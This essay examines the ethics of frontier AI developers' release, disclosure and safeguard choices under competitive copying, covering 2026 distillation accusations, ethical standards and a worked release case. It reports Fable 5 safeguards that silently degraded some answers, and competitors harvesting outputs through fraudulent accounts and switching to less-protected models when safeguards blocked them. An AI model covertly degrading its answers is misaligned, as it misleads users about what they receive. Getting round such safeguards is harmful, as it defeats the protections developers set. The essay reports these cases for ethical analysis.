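# The ethics of release, disclosure and safety decisions by frontier AI developers when competitors may copy them

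## What frontier developers decide and how competitors copy them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026, the main American ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT) and xAI (Grok). Several Chinese companies are close behind: Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Xiaomi (MiMo) and Zhipu (GLM), which operates abroad as Z.ai. Each company has to decide who gets access to each model it trains, what to disclose about it, and how much protection to put around it.

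Developers decide who gets a model and when, and they have many options between releasing it to nobody and releasing it to everybody. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a company can share the trained model itself or only the ability to send it questions, and can share with the public, screened applicants or a few trusted researchers. It can also release in stages, to more people or in stronger versions over time. In 2026 Anthropic offered its Fable model to the general public but not Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, according to the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

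Disclosure covers what a developer reveals about a model's training, test results and protections. In June 2026, Anthropic reversed one disclosure decision within days. Fable 5 had safeguards that quietly interfered with answers to some requests related to AI research, and the company estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about new models, objected to a product that silently corrupts its replies to questions about designing AI chips. A day later, Willison quoted the company's new policy, under which flagged requests would visibly fall back to another model. Anthropic called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff". It had an understandable reason for hiding the safeguards, since outsiders can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be sturdier and takes longer to build.

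Safeguards, also called mitigations, are measures that stop people from misusing or stealing a model and stop the model from acting harmfully. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking customers' identities, and securing the computers that hold it. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities call for which safeguards. One company's choice of safeguards can shift a problem to another company, as happened in a 2026 case. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff tried to extract Fable's skill at cyber tasks and gave up when its safeguards degraded the results. They then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models to be less well protected.

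### Copying capabilities and copying conduct

Competitors copy both capabilities and practices. Capability copying means reproducing what another developer's model can do, or matching it sooner because of what that developer released or revealed. Practice copying means imitating how another developer behaves, including how long it tests before a launch, what it keeps secret, which safeguards it adopts and how much it hurries.

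Wasil and colleagues describe a harmful form of practice copying in a thought experiment with 20 developers, all within three months of catching the leader. A careful company feels pressure to cut back on safety to keep up, which lowers the average level of caution and increases the pressure on every other company. This can happen without any company acquiring another's technology. The mechanism is plausible, and it can also increase caution, as the spread of safety frameworks suggests.

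Copying a developer's model and copying its conduct raise different moral questions. A developer whose model is copied has provided a tool, which raises the question of how responsible it is for what others do with that tool. If a competitor instead copies the developer's haste, it is following an example or responding to pressure that it could have resisted. The remedies also conflict, because secrecy slows the copying of capabilities, but a company that hides its testing and safeguards gives competitors no good practice to imitate.

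### The channels of capability copying

The most familiar way to copy a developer is to work from what it publishes. A competitor reads a paper describing how the developer built a model, writes its own code, gathers its own data, pays for computing power and trains a model from scratch. It also needs people who know how to manage a training run. Wasil and colleagues think that the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, probably sped up the development of similar models by revealing algorithmic insights, attracting publicity and encouraging open-source tools. They suggest more tentatively that the 2022 Chinchilla paper, which worked out how to split a training budget between a larger model and more data, increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models.

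Distillation saves part of that effort. It means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". In its simplest form, the student's developer collects many prompts *x* and the teacher's answers *y*, and adjusts the student's parameters *θ* to make those answers more probable by minimising −Σ log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*). The developer doesn't need to see the teacher's parameters. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, so that the student improves by trial and error. Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that frontier developers routinely distil their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission.

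A competitor can also copy the model itself. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and a model has open weights if anyone can download them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) stresses that such a release cannot be undone. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it. Anyone with the weights can also disable the safeguards, or train the model further to add abilities that the developer never tested. The paper credits openness with benefits such as outside scrutiny, faster progress and less concentrated control, and judges that it had done more good than harm for most software and AI up to that point. Its concern is with some of the more capable models to come. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do much the same things as someone who downloads open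 ones, so a developer with poor security in effect lets others decide whether its model is released.

Staff have knowledge that no paper contains. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) write in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a large computing budget does not guarantee a powerful model, because training one is a hard engineering task that requires talented researchers. They add that the largest spenders may develop efficiency improvements and keep them to themselves. A competitor that hires a researcher from one of these developers can gain some of this knowledge, such as which experiments failed, even if a contract forbids the researcher to take documents.

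Sometimes a competitor decides to pursue a capability just because it learns that the capability is possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competitor gives an approach a 30% chance of working, that trying it costs $100 million, and that success would be worth $250 million. The expected return is $75 million, less than the cost, so the competitor does not try. Then a developer demonstrates a working system without revealing anything about the method. If the competitor now puts the chance at 90%, the expected return rises to $225 million and the project goes ahead. To prevent this, the developer would have to hide the capability itself.

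### The distillation accusations of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which the company does not sell in China. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies earlier that month, in a memo to a US House committee. Anthropic then accused Alibaba in a letter to US lawmakers, which according to Lawfare cited 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. By September, Anthropic was attributing campaigns to seven Chinese developers. It gave no count for one of them, SenseTime. The daily averages in the table are calculated from the reported totals.

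| Developer | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
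| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | | |

The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate during the two weeks counted was more than three times as high.

The accused companies have mostly kept silent. None of the first three had answered publicly when TechInformed covered the February statement, and Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, who formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime. He called the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic and said distillation was a widely adopted technique. SenseTime appeared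 on Anthropic's list three months later. China's Ministry of Commerce replied after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, the ministry rejected the charge as lacking any actual evidence and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

Three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, sided with Anthropic in September. Their advisory named StepFun and the five companies in the table other than Xiaomi. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, as quoted in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed this as an attack on China's development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

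Large-scale harvesting looks likely, even though Anthropic is an interested party, but how much it contributed is a separate question. Anthropic cites network addresses, account metadata that in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff, and in some cases corroboration from industry partners. The agencies' advisory adds weight to the accusations. Anthropic competes with these companies, however, and uses the accusations to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

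Distillation's contribution to Chinese progress is much less certain, because a count of exchanges does not measure what a student model learned from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that a developer without its own training pipeline for a skill can improve greatly in that skill with a little distilled data, but that most distillation is rather benign work such as cleaning up existing data. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can deliver significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

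In the same research, Anthropic found that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the harvested exchanges contain little on those subjects, because general reasoning carries over from one field to another. The safeguards do not carry over, in part because filters, monitoring and account bans run on the first developer's servers and are not in the answers that a student model learns from. Anthropic also saw no distillation attempts on the Mythos models that it kept from the public, so the decision to release a model probably affects its exposure to distillation. Technical countermeasures may also reduce that exposure. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites early results from Anthropic in October, in which new safeguards cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, though Anthropic was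 assessing its own defences.

### What a lag shows

A competitor can react to a launch quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A finished copy takes longer, because the harvested data still has to go into a training run. The usual measure for finished models is the lag, the time between the first model reaching a given level on a test and a follower's model reaching it.

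The lag between releases is not reliable evidence of whether a follower copied, and people draw opposite conclusions from a short one. The Chinese ministry said its accusers ignore the extremely short interval between American and Chinese releases, presumably because it leaves too little time for copying. Anthropic argues that observers mistake rapid Chinese progress for independent innovation when it depends in significant part on American models. A follower that matches a model within weeks must have begun most of its work before the launch, but it may have distilled the leader's earlier models or added data from the new one late in training, as MiniMax apparently set out to do. A longer lag does not prove copying either, because the follower may have worked independently and finished later.

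How closely a follower's model appears to match a leader's also depends on the test. Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote of foreign models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If distillation helps much more with some skills than with others, a follower can match the leader on one test and remain well behind on another.

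For ethics, it is more useful to know how much later the follower would have arrived if the leader had acted differently than to know the lag between them, but nobody observes this directly. Suppose a developer releases a model in January and a competitor matches it in September. The lag is eight months, regardless of when the competitor would have got there without the release. But the release brought the capability forward by two months if the competitor would otherwise have got there in November, and by sixteen months if it would otherwise have needed until January two years after the release.

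### Cheaper computing and the leaders' advantage

Capabilities would spread even if nobody copied anyone, because the cost of training a model to a given level of performance keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to better hardware and better algorithms. The performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, and up to 2022 the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

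Falling costs have two effects. The access effect lets more actors afford a given capability, and the performance effect gives every actor a better model for the same money. If a capability costs $100 million to train today and costs fall tenfold every two years, the rate Mosaic claimed, a company with $10 million can afford it after two years and a research group with $1 million after four. Meanwhile, a leader that keeps spending $100 million can, after two years, train a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start, so it stays ahead of the smaller actors that reach the old frontier.

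Pilz and colleagues' model is conceptual, and they describe conditions under which the lead shrinks. If more computing power stops making a model more useful for some task, followers catch up on that task. The gap could also narrow if frontier developers put safety ahead of further capability. For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues hold budgets constant, although the largest spenders have historically raised theirs, which widens the gap. They also assume that each actor uses only models it trained itself, but open weights and distillation let followers benefit from models trained by others.

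The developers that spend the most tend to reach new capabilities first, so they will probably also be the first to reach dangerous ones. Society can prepare defences in the time between that discovery and wider access. Publishing the model's weights ends this period immediately, while withholding them extends it by an amount that depends partly on competitors, who may be weeks or years from the same result and may also be following the developer's example. This raises the question of when a competitor's likely behaviour changes what a developer ought to do.

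## Choosing an ethical standard

There are six broad ethical standards for judging decisions like these, and a company can add duties of its own through its charter or legal form. The choice of standard affects how much competitors' likely actions matter. They matter a great deal to someone who judges a developer purely by results, but may hardly matter to someone who believes a company must never risk strangers' lives. Developers tend to mix the standards without saying so.

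### Weighing expected consequences

On the simplest standard, a developer should choose the option with the best expected results for everybody. The developer assigns a probability *p* and a value *v* to each possible outcome of each option, then picks the option with the highest total Σ *pv*. Benefits lost through delay count in full. If a model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a month, holding it back for three months would mean 3,000 more deaths, so the delay must be expected to prevent at least that much harm. Competition matters only for its effects. It helps when it makes useful models cheaper and does harm when it makes developers careless.

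Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reasoned roughly like this in September 2026, when he urged companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026* (2026) reports that he still wants AI's benefits but thinks unusual care is worthwhile "so long as we use the time we gain well". That condition matters because a delay that nobody uses has drawbacks and no benefit.

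In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), who runs OpenAI, writes that the company's nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was misplaced in retrospect. He also promises to err on the side of caution and relax constraints as evidence comes in. The harmless outcome doesn't settle whether the nervousness was a mistake. If the chance of serious harm was 5%, the worry would look misplaced afterwards nineteen times out of twenty, and waiting to release the weights could still have been right.

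The estimates are the weak point, since the company that makes them usually earns more by releasing. William Saunders worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, which tried to work out how to control systems smarter than people. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he objects that simply picking the action with the best predicted results gives no protection against a wrong picture of the world or corrupted thinking. He notes that plausible arguments of this kind supported both joining the Manhattan Project and using its bombs on Japan.

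### Duties to others and Kant's test

Most people think that a good overall outcome does not justify every way of reaching it. A surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. By the same reasoning, a developer has a duty not to impose a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it, even if others would gain more than those people lose. Altman spoke in these terms when an interviewer raised the claim that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. According to The Indian Express, he replied that companies must act so that they do not take such a risk, whether the figure is ten, eight or six percent. Someone who weighed only consequences would first want to know what the world stood to gain.

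Immanuel Kant's test for finding duties is to imagine a world in which everyone in your position acts on the same rule as you, for the same purpose. If you could not achieve your purpose in that world, or could not want such a world, you may not act on the rule. Suppose one company leads another by a month, and both test their models for six months before launch. The leader considers halving its testing time to get further ahead. If both companies did this, the lead would still be one month, and the public would get two models that had been tested less. The plan works only if the other company does not follow it, so the leader would be making an exception of itself.

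The result depends on how the company words its rule. "I will halve my testing when a less careful company is about to overtake me" sounds more respectable, but every company can believe that it is the careful one, so they all rush again. "I will drop tests that no longer find anything" passes easily. Critics also object that a company that follows a rule its rivals ignore may just let those rivals take its place.

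A ban on imposing risk cannot be absolute either, because anyone who drives imposes some. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt. Saunders could accept the test on that evidence, but thinks a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high. Once the duty has a threshold, somebody has to estimate whether a model's risk exceeds it, which brings back much of the guesswork.

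### Justifying the risk to those who bear it

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A developer that accepts this view has to compare the objections of the people affected one at a time, so it cannot add up many people's small gains to outweigh one person's grave loss. It could not justify endangering a stranger by its wish to beat a competitor, though the prospect of cheaper medicine for that stranger might be a justification.

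A stricter version requires actual consent. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public shows that consent is normally limited to investors, who can read about the risks and decline to buy, while bystanders cannot decline the risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company's prospectus covers little of the risk to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus for AI. The prospectus does include some of that risk: the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) found, among nearly 100 pages of risk factors, a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies develop it irresponsibly.

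Nobody can ask eight billion people for consent, and requiring everyone's agreement would let one person block any model or power station. People who take consent seriously therefore look for substitutes. Saunders wants decision-makers without a financial conflict of interest and, ideally, some way of measuring public opinion, including outside the United States. Altman writes that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not by AI companies alone.

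Scanlon's followers also disagree about how to measure an objection. If releasing a model exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death each, each has only a slight objection in advance. But on average one of them will die, and that person's objection is as serious as any. A company can reach opposite verdicts on the release depending on which objection it counts.

### Professional and research ethics

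Doctors and engineers have duties to the public that their employers cannot cancel. Scientists have similar norms for dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm. Funders of research on dangerous pathogens often require a review before the experiments begin and again before publication, and the reviewers look for a safer way to get the same benefit. Competition does little to weaken these obligations. Even lawyers, who may argue one side of a case hard because the court also hears the other, may not do everything that would help their clients.

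*Excuses, excuses* (2025) applies these ideas to the people who build AI. Drawing on earlier studies of developers, it argues that they are central to the business but marginal as moral agents. Developers feel responsible for more than their job description, but they lack a professional community that would examine their choices, and their workplaces often make it hard to act on their convictions. They also have an excuse, known as the problem of many hands, because when hundreds of people contribute to a model, each can say that somebody else made the decision that mattered.

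In *When AI Moves Downstream*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf compare two cases to consider how far developers are responsible for what others do with their software. The developer of a compiler, a general tool that turns code into a working program, has little responsibility for the programs people make with it. The developer of software that matches DNA samples has more, because the tool is specialised and the data is sensitive. With AI, they find that its riskiness, the developer's choice of training data and the lack of control over users all point towards more responsibility, and only its generality points towards less. Lack of control points towards more responsibility because the developer usually gave up that control when it chose how to release the software.

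Not everyone in the field accepts this. Grodzinsky and colleagues discuss interviews by Widder and others (2022) with contributors to an open-source project for making deepfakes (convincing fake videos of real people). Some thought their own part was insignificant because interchangeable alternatives existed. Others were working to make harmful uses harder. No professional body could discipline either group, and AI has nothing like a medical licence. An engineer who refuses to approve a launch may lose their job and be replaced by someone who will approve it.

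### Competing without exploiting market failures

The philosopher Joseph Heath bases his ethical standard on the reason societies let companies pursue profit. His book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) relies on an economic theorem that, under ideal conditions, competition between profit-seeking companies leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The conditions include good information, no company with power over prices, and no externalities, which are costs such as pollution that fall on people outside the deal. When a condition is not met, economists call the result a market failure. A company that profits from such a failure loses the justification for seeking profit, so Heath's central rule is that companies must not exploit market failures.

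This allows plenty of rivalry. In Heath's example, we don't want a petrol-station owner who is about to cut prices to wonder how he would like it if the station across the street did the same, because applying the golden rule would spoil the competition that benefits drivers. But the owner may not dump waste oil in the river to pay for the price cut. Heath also tells companies to reduce the gap between what sellers and buyers know, and not to oppose regulation that corrects market failures.

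Heath's rules for business in general are easy to apply to AI. Under them, a developer may undercut a competitor and take its customers. But if it saves money on safeguards and people who never used its model suffer the resulting attacks, it profits from an externality. Fable 5's hidden safeguards left Anthropic's paying customers with less information than Anthropic had.

Endörfer and Larue (2024), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, reply that even a perfectly efficient market can ruin people. They imagine Ann, who grows red apples, and Bob, who grows blue ones. Buyers come to prefer blue apples, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann, who has no savings, starves to death while Bob prospers. Nobody broke Heath's rule, because nobody exploited a market failure. Heath holds that the benefits of competition as a whole outweigh such harms. Endörfer and Larue answer that the market in their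 example was efficient both before and after the change, so there was no overall gain to outweigh Ann's death.

The market-failures approach is also hard to apply in real markets. To avoid profiting from any market failure, managers would have to know what a perfect market would have produced, and nobody does. If Heath instead requires only that deals benefit both parties, he permits too much. Steinberg (2017) rejects the approach for real markets in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*. Endörfer and Larue would revise it to allow mutually beneficial deals, provided that companies do not discriminate and do not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. This version suits frontier AI better than the original, because a developer can foresee that attackers will misuse a model long before anyone could calculate an efficient outcome.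 It remains unclear what a company owes for the risk of a disaster so large that it could never pay the damages.

### Character and integrity

A developer can also try to do what an honest, fair and courageous company would do, and to act on the values it professes. Competition tests this, since restraint is easy until a rival is ready to take advantage of it. Altman has written that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of what people can do) has a "ring of power" quality that leads people to do crazy things. According to Euronews (2026), his remedy is to share the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring.

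Saunders judged OpenAI partly by its character. The company gave him and other departing employees agreements under which they could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised it, and it kept these agreements secret from current staff. He concluded that he could not trust an organisation that did this with a dangerous technology. OpenAI took steps to undo the arrangement, but by his account only after it became public. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a company could treat former staff badly and still test its models well.

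Heath is dismissive of ethics based on character because he thinks that organisations shape behaviour more than personal virtue does. He also thinks that people mostly do wrong by talking themselves into it, so he would rather teach them to recognise their own rationalisations. This is a good argument against relying on decent individuals in a company that rewards haste, but a weaker one against judging the company itself, because secrecy and the treatment of dissenters are part of the environment that Heath thinks shapes behaviour.

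### Saunders's mixed standard

Saunders combines several of these standards in eight principles for people who build AGI. He looked for rules that would be good for anyone in a similar position to adopt, including someone mistaken or biased. Philosophers call this approach rule consequentialism, which means following rules that are justified by their consequences.

Two of his principles apply to high-risk decisions. A company should seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, and should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He suggests that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but ten times might be, if independent people have reviewed the case. He also ranks types of evidence, from mathematical proof at the top to "vibes" at the bottom. Where a catastrophe is possible, he considers it unacceptable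 to patch a dangerous behaviour without understanding it, because nobody would know how many similar problems remain.

Four more principles deal with racing. Saunders says a company races when it does something that would otherwise be bad for others and justifies it by claiming that its own victory is better for the world than a rival's. Under these principles, such a company should write down when it would stop, find out how close its rivals are, weigh the harm of losing against the harm of racing, and seriously attempt alternatives such as negotiation. Saunders adds that a competitor that got close by copying may be unable to overtake the leader. If the leader speeds up to escape, it may be producing the progress that the competitor copies to stay close.

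The remaining principles are not to give power to anyone who can't be held accountable, and to notice when you can no longer uphold your own principles, in which case Saunders thinks leaving is the safest default. Such principles can influence a company. When OpenAI was drafting its safety framework, a senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release a model rated "Critical", the most dangerous level. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit not to release models rated High or Critical unless it could reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted that commitment.

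Saunders says he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting. That makes sense for irreversible failures, but a tenfold margin would block nearly every release that carries a large risk, perhaps including one that would help the public prepare for a more reckless company's model.

### Duties from charters and legal form

Some developers have accepted duties that others have not. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, a legal term for an obligation to put someone else's interests first. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Most companies would respond to such a competitor by speeding up. OpenAI later capped its shareholders'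 returns to reduce its incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous, as it explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

The newer statements are weaker. Altman left the promise to step aside out of *Our principles* in April 2026, although he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects before going further. Euronews reported this as the end of the promise, but OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June, so the promise's status is unclear. OpenAI had already cut its mission statement from several sentences to one in 2024, dropping any mention of safety, as Willison (2026) shows in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the loss of the word "safely" with the company's restructuring as a for-profit business. Deleting a promise deprives outsiders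 of a standard to which they could hold the company, although the moral reasons for the promise remain.

Legal form creates a firmer but vague duty. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Delaware law requires the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does not fix how much weight each should get, so a board that added up expected consequences and a board that refused to endanger outsiders could both claim to comply. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls the corporation, but the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the company, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the corporation's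 board.

Anthropic filed for a stock listing on October 26, 2026. By November 19 it was about to become the most valuable public benefit corporation, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). OpenAI has put off its own listing. Sam Altman said going public now could pressure the company to put investors' expectations before safety, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026).

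A stock market listing leaves the balancing duty in place and makes it easier to enforce in one respect. Delaware lets stockholders sue to enforce this duty only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the valuation of up to $2 trillion that the L.A. Times mentions, 2% would be worth up to $40 billion, so the $2 million threshold would let far smaller stockholders sue. People whom a model might harm cannot sue to enforce the duty unless they also own enough shares.

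The pressure on directors may change more than their duty does. Ordinary shareholders will have little power over Anthropic, because its founders will hold 50.1% of the general votes and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. The company also warned investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, and wondered whether competition from permissive Chinese models would make American companies rethink their guardrails (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

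Much of this pressure exists even without a stock market listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but otherwise slow down only together with the rest of the industry, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

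### One case under all six standards

Suppose a company has trained a model that speeds up medical research but also finds flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids. A rival will release a similar model in four months. The company has already told software makers about the flaws, and the repairs will be ready by then, so its options differ only in what happens during the four months. Public release would let researchers save 500 lives a month, but it would carry a 5% chance over the four months of an attack that kills 50,000 people. Releasing the model only to screened researchers would save 400 lives a month and reduce the chance of the attack to 0.5%. All these figures are invented.

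| Option for the four months | Lives saved by research | Expected deaths from attack | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 2,000 | 2,500 | −500 |
| Screened researchers only | 1,600 | 250 | 1,350 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that weighs consequences would choose screened access, but that choice depends on the chance of an attack, *p*. If screening always cuts that chance tenfold, public release does better when 2,000 − 50,000*p* is greater than 1,600 − 5,000*p*, or when *p* is below about 0.9%. Two honest people with the same values could therefore disagree because one estimates *p* at 0.5% and the other at 5%.

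Professional ethics also supports screened access, but for different reasons. Reviewers of dual-use research would note that screening keeps 80% of the medical benefit and removes 90% of the danger. They would also want somebody outside the company to check that the screening works. On Heath's view, public release is objectionable because the harm falls on strangers. If a life counts as $10 million, the expected harm is $25 billion, and a company that earned $3 billion in those months would profit only because it did not pay for that harm. With screened access the expected harm is $2.5 billion, which the company could cover by charging laboratories for a benefit worth $16 billion, and it may still reach those customers before its rival does.

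A company of good character would probably choose screened access too, but people who judge by character would also consider its reasons. A company that would have waited if its rival were four years behind should not tell the public that it is releasing the model early for patients' sake.

Someone with a strict duty against endangering others would object even to screened access, because a 0.5% chance of killing 50,000 people is still a serious risk and the potential victims have not agreed to it. Holding back would mean failing to save 1,600 people, so the disagreement is about whether endangering people is worse than failing to save them. Screened access passes Kant's test more easily, because the company could want every developer to limit access while others repair the flaws, though it could not want them all to release early in order to be first. Saunders's margin is between these two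 standards in strictness. The benefits of screened access are 6.4 times the expected deaths, and the company would have to cut the chance of an attack to 0.32% to reach ten times.

Comparing people's objections one at a time can favour public release even when more people would be expected to die. Suppose a million patients could benefit and 100 million people depend on the vulnerable systems. Moving from screened to public access improves each patient's chance of survival by 1 in 2,500 and raises everyone else's risk of death by about 1 in 44,000. Each patient's objection to screened access is then about 18 times stronger than any bystander's objection to public access. If one compares final losses instead of risks, a bystander killed in an attack loses as much as a patient who dies waiting. Scanlon allows numbers to break such ties, which favours screened access because fewer people would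 be expected to die. Under a consent standard, patients can accept a risk for themselves but not on behalf of everyone who uses electricity.

How far behind the rival is also matters more under some ethical standards than others. If the rival were one month behind, and its release brought both the cures and the attacks to everyone from then on, screened access would save about 460 more lives than public release, down from 1,850. Waiting would still save more lives, but a smaller drawback, such as losing revenue that would have paid for safety research, could now outweigh that benefit. For someone who believes in a duty not to endanger others, the shorter lead makes no such difference, because the company would still have made possible any attack carried out with its model before the rival's release.

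## Working out how copying changes responsibility

A developer may argue that a rival would release a similar model anyway, which seems to lessen the developer's responsibility for any harm. Critics may argue that rivals will release such models because the developer did, which seems to increase that responsibility. Both claims depend on what rivals would have done if the developer had acted differently, and both can be partly true of the same release.

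### The replaceability argument

According to the replaceability argument, an act is permissible, or less wrong, because someone else would do it anyway. A developer that wants to release a dangerous model could set it out like this:

1. If we withhold the model, a rival will release one that can do the same things.
2. The rival's model will do at least as much harm as ours, and about as soon.
3. The rival will do this whatever we do.
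4. An act that leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been is not wrong.

If all four statements are true, releasing the model is not wrong. The first three are predictions, and the last is a moral claim. Some safety frameworks apply similar reasoning in competitor clauses, which let a developer change its safeguards because of what a rival does.

The argument that others would act anyway predates frontier AI. In October 2016, British MPs debated suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia over alleged war crimes in Yemen. Foreign secretary Boris Johnson replied that Britain would be vacating "a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries" with fewer scruples (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*). Companies make similar claims. McKesson was the largest opioid distributor in the United States from 2006 to 2012, and its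 spokeswoman said that anyone who thought the company influenced the volume of prescriptions misunderstood its role. But a single company can make a large difference even in a market with many sellers. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman) contrasts McKesson's statement with evidence that Purdue Pharma's marketing of OxyContin increased sales and overdose deaths.

The prediction that a rival will release the same thing deserves suspicion when it comes from somebody who profits from it. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, Eisikovits (2024) points out that AI companies profit from adoption and so have an interest in making it look inevitable. He compares AI with smartphones, which people treated as a fact of life until evidence of harm to teenagers led American school districts to start banning them. His argument is about the adoption of AI in general. A prediction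 about a rival's release is more credible when it concerns one capability that several companies are visibly close to, as is often the case in 2026.

A rival that arrives later would have caused only part of the harm anyway. If it needs four months to catch up, nobody else would have caused the harm done in those four months, and software makers could have used the time to fix their software. The rival may also fail to catch up, so a developer that is 70% sure a rival would cause the later harm anyway should discount its responsibility for that harm by at most 70%.

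The claim that the rival will act "whatever we do" is the hardest to defend, because the release itself can help or prompt the rival to act. It may supply outputs for distillation, prove that a method works or alarm the rival's investors. Many developers also say they hope to raise industry standards by setting a good example, which is inconsistent with believing that their rivals' conduct is fixed.

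### George, the bandits and the two gunmen

Even if every prediction is correct, the moral claim may be wrong. Bernard Williams (1973) gave the best-known counterexample in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. George is a chemist in poor health who has small children and cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will advance the research faster. If only consequences matter, George should take the job, since his family would have an income and the weapons would be developed later.

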